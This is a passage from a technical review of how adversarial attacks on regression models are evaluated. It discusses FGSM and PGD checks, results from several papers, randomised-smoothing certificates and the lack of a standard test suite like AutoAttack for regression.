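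Another test is to run the attack with a very large budget. Carlini and colleagues expect a classifier's accuracy to fall to the level of random guessing when the distortion is large enough. A regression model has no such level, but its predictions on other inputs can serve as a reference. If the heart-rate model predicts 180 bpm for some other patient, then some perturbation within a budget large enough to turn the first patient's signal into the second's must produce a reading of at least 180.

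Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. If only one random start in 100 leads to the worst error, an attacker who tries 100 starts still has a 37% chance of missing it, and the results may agree closely with each other anyway. The noise check is also easy to pass when there are many features. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per example, but in a linear model with 10,000 equally important features, the best of 10,000 random sign patterns would typically achieve only about 4% of the worst-case change. An attack that achieved 10% would therefore pass the check while falling 90% short of the worst case.

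Adding steps to an attack helps only if the steps can cover the permitted range. The PGD attack that Su and colleagues used on forecasting models couldn't always cross that range, and doubling the number of steps would have revealed this.

Gradient-free attacks are useful when the model's derivative is zero or unreliable, because they can estimate a slope by comparing outputs at two points some distance apart. If the heart-rate display rounds to whole numbers, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, but raising the first feature by 0.5 gives a reading of 74 and lowering it by 0.5 gives 70. The difference recovers the slope of 4 bpm per unit. Carlini and colleagues regard a gradient-free attack that beats a white-box one as strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the two on each example because averages can hide the failures.

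An evaluator who runs several attacks should take the largest error found for each example before averaging. If one attack causes errors of 10 and 2 bpm on two patients and another causes errors of 2 and 10 bpm, each attack averages 6 bpm, but the largest errors found for each patient average 10 bpm.

The closed form is useful even if the model isn't linear. Almost any smooth model behaves linearly when the budget is small enough, so the change in output should approach ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If an attack falls well short of this at a tiny budget, it has a fault unrelated to the model's curvature.

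### A linear model where no search is needed

In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) used FGSM to attack a linear model of path loss, the weakening of a radio signal between a base station and a user. The data were 105,842 records from a simulated 28 GHz network in central Boston. The input features included each user's coordinates, the signal's angles of arrival, its travel time and the received power. The attack raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40 and lowered R², the share of variance that the model explains, from 0.80 to 0.72.

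Since the model is linear, the closed form gives its worst error without any search. Let s = ε‖w‖₁ be the largest possible shift in the prediction. An untargeted attacker adds s to the size of every residual, so the worst mean squared error is

MSE + 2s · MAE + s²

where MSE and MAE are the clean mean squared and mean absolute errors. Legashev and colleagues don't report the weights or the MAE, so this can't confirm their result, but it can be worked backwards. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the MAE is about 4.95 decibels (dB), and a shift of about 1.2 dB explains the increase in error.

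However, the paper describes an attack meant to raise the predicted loss, which moves every prediction upwards and shrinks some errors. If the clean residuals average zero, the middle term disappears and the shift must be about √(51.40 − 38.51) = 3.6 dB. The same reported error could therefore come from either of two shifts that differ by a factor of three, depending on the attacker's goal.

The paper prints the perturbation budget as 1^−10, which would equal 1, but it almost certainly means 10^−10. A shift of 1.2 to 3.6 dB would then require weights that add up to between 12 and 36 billion. Weights this large are possible because the features seem to be in raw units. Changing a coordinate by 10^−10 metres does nothing, but received power is in watts, and a signal that starts at 1 watt and loses 100 dB arrives with only 10^−10 watts, so the perturbation could be as large as the signal itself.

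The detection results support the same conclusion. Legashev and colleagues trained a LightGBM classifier to recognise the altered records, and it did so with about 98% precision and recall, which would be very unlikely if the perturbation were negligible for every feature. Scaling the features before attacking them would have made the budget meaningful.

### Six tasks and four ways of training

Nguyen and Raff present a harder case because their networks aren't linear. They used five public datasets, one with two targets, giving six prediction tasks. The smallest dataset has 506 records of Boston house prices with 13 features, and the largest has 107,856 records of software behaviour with 482 features. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLUs, as wide as its input. They attacked the networks with the FGSM and ten-step PGD described earlier, using an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a PGD step size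 of 0.025.

They trained each network in four ways. The plain version minimised squared error. Another used the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives large errors less influence. A third, gradient regularisation, added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the input.

The last method was their own, a stability penalty called ANSR. For each training example, it samples 100 random points nearby and compares the network's outputs there with its output at the example. The penalty is

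λ · average of (f(x) − f(x + u))², counting only changes larger than |y − y′|

Here u is a random displacement, y′ is the true value for the nearest other training example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold allows legitimate changes in the prediction. If two neighbouring houses differ in price by £20,000, the penalty is zero when the network's prediction changes by £10,000 between them.

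The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over six retrainings:

| Task | Plain, no attack | Plain, FGSM | Plain, PGD | Pseudo-Huber, PGD | Gradient penalty, PGD | Stability penalty, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 354 | 1,910 | 287 |
| Position of CT scans | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 545 | 376 | 321 |
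| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.287 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Ship's compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Ship's turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 0.0154 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

The stability penalty had the lowest error under PGD on five of the six tasks, but the reasons differ. On house prices, it halved the attacked error and left the clean error almost unchanged, so the network became harder to attack. On murders, most of the improvement came from lower clean error, which fell from 1,840 for the plain network to 252, while the error added by the attack fell from about 170 to 35. On turbine decay, the results varied more between training runs than between methods.

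On malware risk, where every true score lies between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 would never have a squared error above 0.25. Under PGD, the plain network's error was above 0.25, and the error of the network with the stability penalty was about 0.25. Nguyen and Raff also combined all three defences, which gave an error of 0.194 under PGD. But the combined model's error on clean inputs was 0.181, nearly three times that of the plain network, so it gained much of its stability by becoming less accurate.

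### Two attacks that agree

Outside the malware task, PGD never raised the error by more than 2% over FGSM, however the network was trained. These small networks may be almost linear within the budget, which would also explain why Gupta and colleagues gained little from refining their linear solution.

But the two attacks' results could also agree because both attacks have the same limitations. Both started at the unaltered input and moved the prediction in the direction of its existing error, so neither could find a larger error in the opposite direction or at a higher peak elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues warn against counting nearly identical attacks as independent evidence, and give iterated FGSM and PGD as an example.

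The worst error could be computed exactly for the smallest network, which predicts house prices. Each of its 13 hidden units is either on or off, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, so a standard linear program can find its highest and lowest outputs. This would take at most 16,384 small linear programs per house. The CT network has 384 hidden units, which is too many to check every combination.

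The malware results contain a clear warning sign that PGD may have missed the worst error. With gradient regularisation, it did slightly less damage than FGSM (0.157 against 0.169). The difference is smaller than the variation between retrainings, but a reliable ten-step attack shouldn't do less damage than a single step within the same budget. PGD could have reached the FGSM perturbation in four steps, and an attacker who kept the more damaging of the two results for each example would have done at least as much damage as FGSM alone.

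The malware network is also the only one with a sigmoid output, which can leave an attack with almost no gradient. Gradient regularisation may have made this worse, since a network can reduce the penalty by pushing its output into the flat part of the sigmoid. Nguyen and Raff's tuned penalty strength was 2.9, 29 times the value the usual theory recommends. Attacking the value that enters the sigmoid would have shown whether the network had become more stable or its gradients had only become too small for the attack to use.

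### Were the defences tested by attacks adapted to them?

An adaptive attack takes account of how a defence works. Nguyen and Raff's attacks partly did this, because they used the gradients of the defended networks. The defences change only the training, so they added no extra component that the attacks could have left untested.

However, they chose the defences' settings to minimise the error under the same PGD attack that they used for the final test, though on separate data. Carlini and colleagues advise against reusing an attack in this way, even when it is the strongest one known, because the defence may learn to resist that attack in particular.

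An attack adapted to the stability penalty would exploit the penalty's reliance on random points. In a linear model with 384 equal weights, a random point within an L∞ budget typically moves the output only about one thirty-fourth as far as the worst point. A network could therefore look stable at all 100 sampled points and still change its output sharply in a direction that none of them came near. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their random points may not cover the region where adversarial examples lie. They report no tests with random starts, transferred perturbations or gradient-free searches, so their errors under attack are best read as lower bounds on the worst error.

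### Averaging over noise

No number of failed attacks can establish an upper bound, which requires a proof. One way to get it is from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every input and perturbation. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(10x), and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, yet multiplying the layers' limits gives L = 20. Exact verification avoids this looseness, but Brau and colleagues note that it is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks. Some researchers instead build networks whose layers have small limits by design.

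Randomised smoothing works with almost any existing model. It replaces the model f with an averaged predictor g:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature

In practice, the software adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the results. A small perturbation barely changes which noisy inputs are likely, so it can't change the average much. If f always stays within a range of width r, then g has a Lipschitz constant of at most

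r / (σ√(2π))

for L2 perturbations. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, proved this bound, which is half the size of an earlier one. The worst case is a model that jumps from the bottom of its range to the top exactly at x. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* derives the constant from this case, with r and σ both equal to 1.

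Suppose the heart-rate model's output always lies between 40 and 200 bpm, so r is 160. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 160/(0.5 × 2.507) ≈ 128 bpm per unit. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the certificate allows a change of up to 64 bpm, but the linear heart-rate model can change by only 2.29 bpm within that budget. Lowering the certified limit to 3.5 bpm would require noise with a standard deviation of about 9 in every feature, which would overwhelm the signal.

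Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a tighter version of the bound in *Detection as Regression*, which depends on where the average lies within its range. For an average of 72 bpm, it limits the attacked output to between 45 and 130 bpm, which is still too wide to be very useful. They point out that this looseness matters less for classifiers, whose scores only run from 0 to 1.

Their solution is to report the median of the noisy predictions instead of the mean. For an L2 budget R, the attacked median must stay between two percentiles of the predictions around the unaltered input:

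Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With R and σ both 0.5, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. Noise gives the linear heart-rate model's predictions a standard deviation of 2.29 bpm around 72, so the percentiles are 69.71 and 74.29. This matches the true worst case exactly, and the calculation doesn't need to know the output's range (in this case, the linear model never gets near its limits).

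Chiang and colleagues used medians to certify the corners of the boxes that object detectors draw. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, applied the same method to the share of a hidden watermark's bits that software can still read from an altered image. This worked better than treating the bits as classification problems, and they attribute the improvement to the way the method handles correlations between bits.

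These certificates apply to the smoothed predictor, so they give no guarantee for the original model. They also assume a bound on the perturbation's L2 length, so covering an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a 784-pixel image would require a certificate for an L2 budget of 14.

### Certificates that use the slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, kept the average but used more information about the model. They estimate the variance v of its noisy predictions and the length G of the averaged predictor's gradient. They then work out which function with these properties would change most under attack. If only the variance is known, the largest change for an L2 budget R is

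√v · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1)

Adding the gradient gives

√(v − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R · G

The last term is the amount a linear model's output would change, and the rest accounts for curvature. For the heart-rate model with R and σ both 0.5, v is 5.25 and G is 4.58. The variance alone gives a limit of 3.00 bpm. When the gradient is also used, the curvature term is zero and the limit falls to 2.29 bpm, which is the exact answer.

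Zhang and Frank tested a version for outputs with a known range on 100 rotated MNIST digits, where the model predicts the angle of rotation. They measured the certified radius, the largest L2 budget within which the prediction provably changes by no more than 10 degrees. It averaged 0.210 with the gradient and 0.090 without it. An earlier method, α-smoothing, averaged 0.120 and failed to certify any radius for six of the 100 images. A perturbation of size 0.210 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about two brightness levels out of 255.

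On photographs of faces, with a tolerance of 6 years in the estimated age, using the gradient gave an average certified radius of 2.152, compared with 0.817 for α-smoothing. But α-smoothing certified a larger radius on 24 of the 100 faces.

They also measured the gap between certificates and attacks. For the largest budget the model can withstand, the bounds are reversed, because the certificate gives a safe radius (a lower bound) and the attack gives an unsafe one (an upper bound). On the digits with σ = 0.5, the smallest unsafe radius that PGD found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The average excludes 18 digits for which PGD found no unsafe perturbation up to a length of 5.0, where the ratios would be much larger. The gap could come from cautious certificates or from a weak attack, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

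For two digits, PGD found an unsafe perturbation inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to errors in estimating the variance and gradient from a limited number of noisy samples. Their certificates hold only with a chosen probability, and even this guarantee relies on an approximation that becomes exact as the number of samples grows. They describe the other 98 certificates as sound, including the 18 that PGD never challenged. However, a failed PGD attack doesn't confirm a certificate, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

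A certificate can also be wrong because of a programming error. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified a classifier on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, despite adversarial examples within that radius. A common routine for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the model look safer than it is. Certified models are therefore worth attacking, because a single error above the certified limit shows that the certificate is wrong.

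### Smoothing as a defence without a certificate

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on Trajectron++ and ADAPT, two models that predict where a car will go. The data came from left turns in a driving simulator and from German roundabouts. PGD altered a car's recorded path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre while keeping the movements physically possible. The defence averaged 20 predictions, with noise added either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration.

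The benefit depended heavily on the model and the noise. The table shows the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, with the noise added only at prediction time:

| Model and data | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions, 0.25 m | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
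| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Controls, 1 m | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.817 | 10.088 |
| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Controls, 0.25 m | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Positions, 1 m | 6.576 | 6.210 | 5.996 | 5.716 |

Light noise in the positions cut Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts by more than half under every attack, but tripled its clean error. Heavy noise in the controls made the attacks more damaging. For ADAPT on left turns, light noise in the controls reduced the error under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

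The last row fails the budget check. The attacks were meant to increase the error, but the error fell as the budget grew and was always lower than with no attack. An attack that found the worst case for the smoothed predictor couldn't give a lower error than no attack, because leaving the path unchanged was always an option. The row above has a milder form of the same problem.

A likely explanation is that the attack followed the gradients of the original model instead of the smoothed one. Schumann and colleagues don't specify which gradients they used. If they used the original model's, the experiment measured how well attacks on that model transfer to the smoothed one, and an attacker who averaged gradients over the noise might cause larger errors. They didn't compute certificates, so the results give no upper bound on the error.

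### Is there a standard test suite?

Researchers can test defended classifiers with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a weak result is less likely to reflect a poor choice of step size. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that re-evaluating more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack showed that earlier tests had overestimated most models' accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case, since a later attack did more damage on 16 of 20 defended models.

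AutoAttack can't be run unchanged on a model that predicts a number, and there appears to be no equivalent for regression in general. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores. The third part searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A regression model has no class scores or decision boundary for the first three to use.

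Some methods for attacking classifiers could also be used on regression models. Auto-PGD could maximise the output in one run and minimise it in another, and so could a gradient-free search. In Croce and Hein's tests on classifiers, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum for every number of steps they tried, from 25 to 1,000. Nobody seems to have shown that it has the same advantage on regression models, whose loss surfaces differ from those of classifiers.

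Existing benchmarks cover only parts of the problem. DispBench standardises attacks on models that estimate disparity, but it doesn't cover tabular data or sensor signals. *TabAttackBench* (2025) covers tabular data but measures misclassification.

Without a shared suite, each study chooses its own attack, budget and units. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack on an undefended model of wine data raised the root mean square error from 0.75 to more than 15. The attack by Gupta and colleagues raised the mean absolute error of a wine-quality model by less than a quarter. Running both attacks on both models, with the same budget and measure of error, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the attacks.
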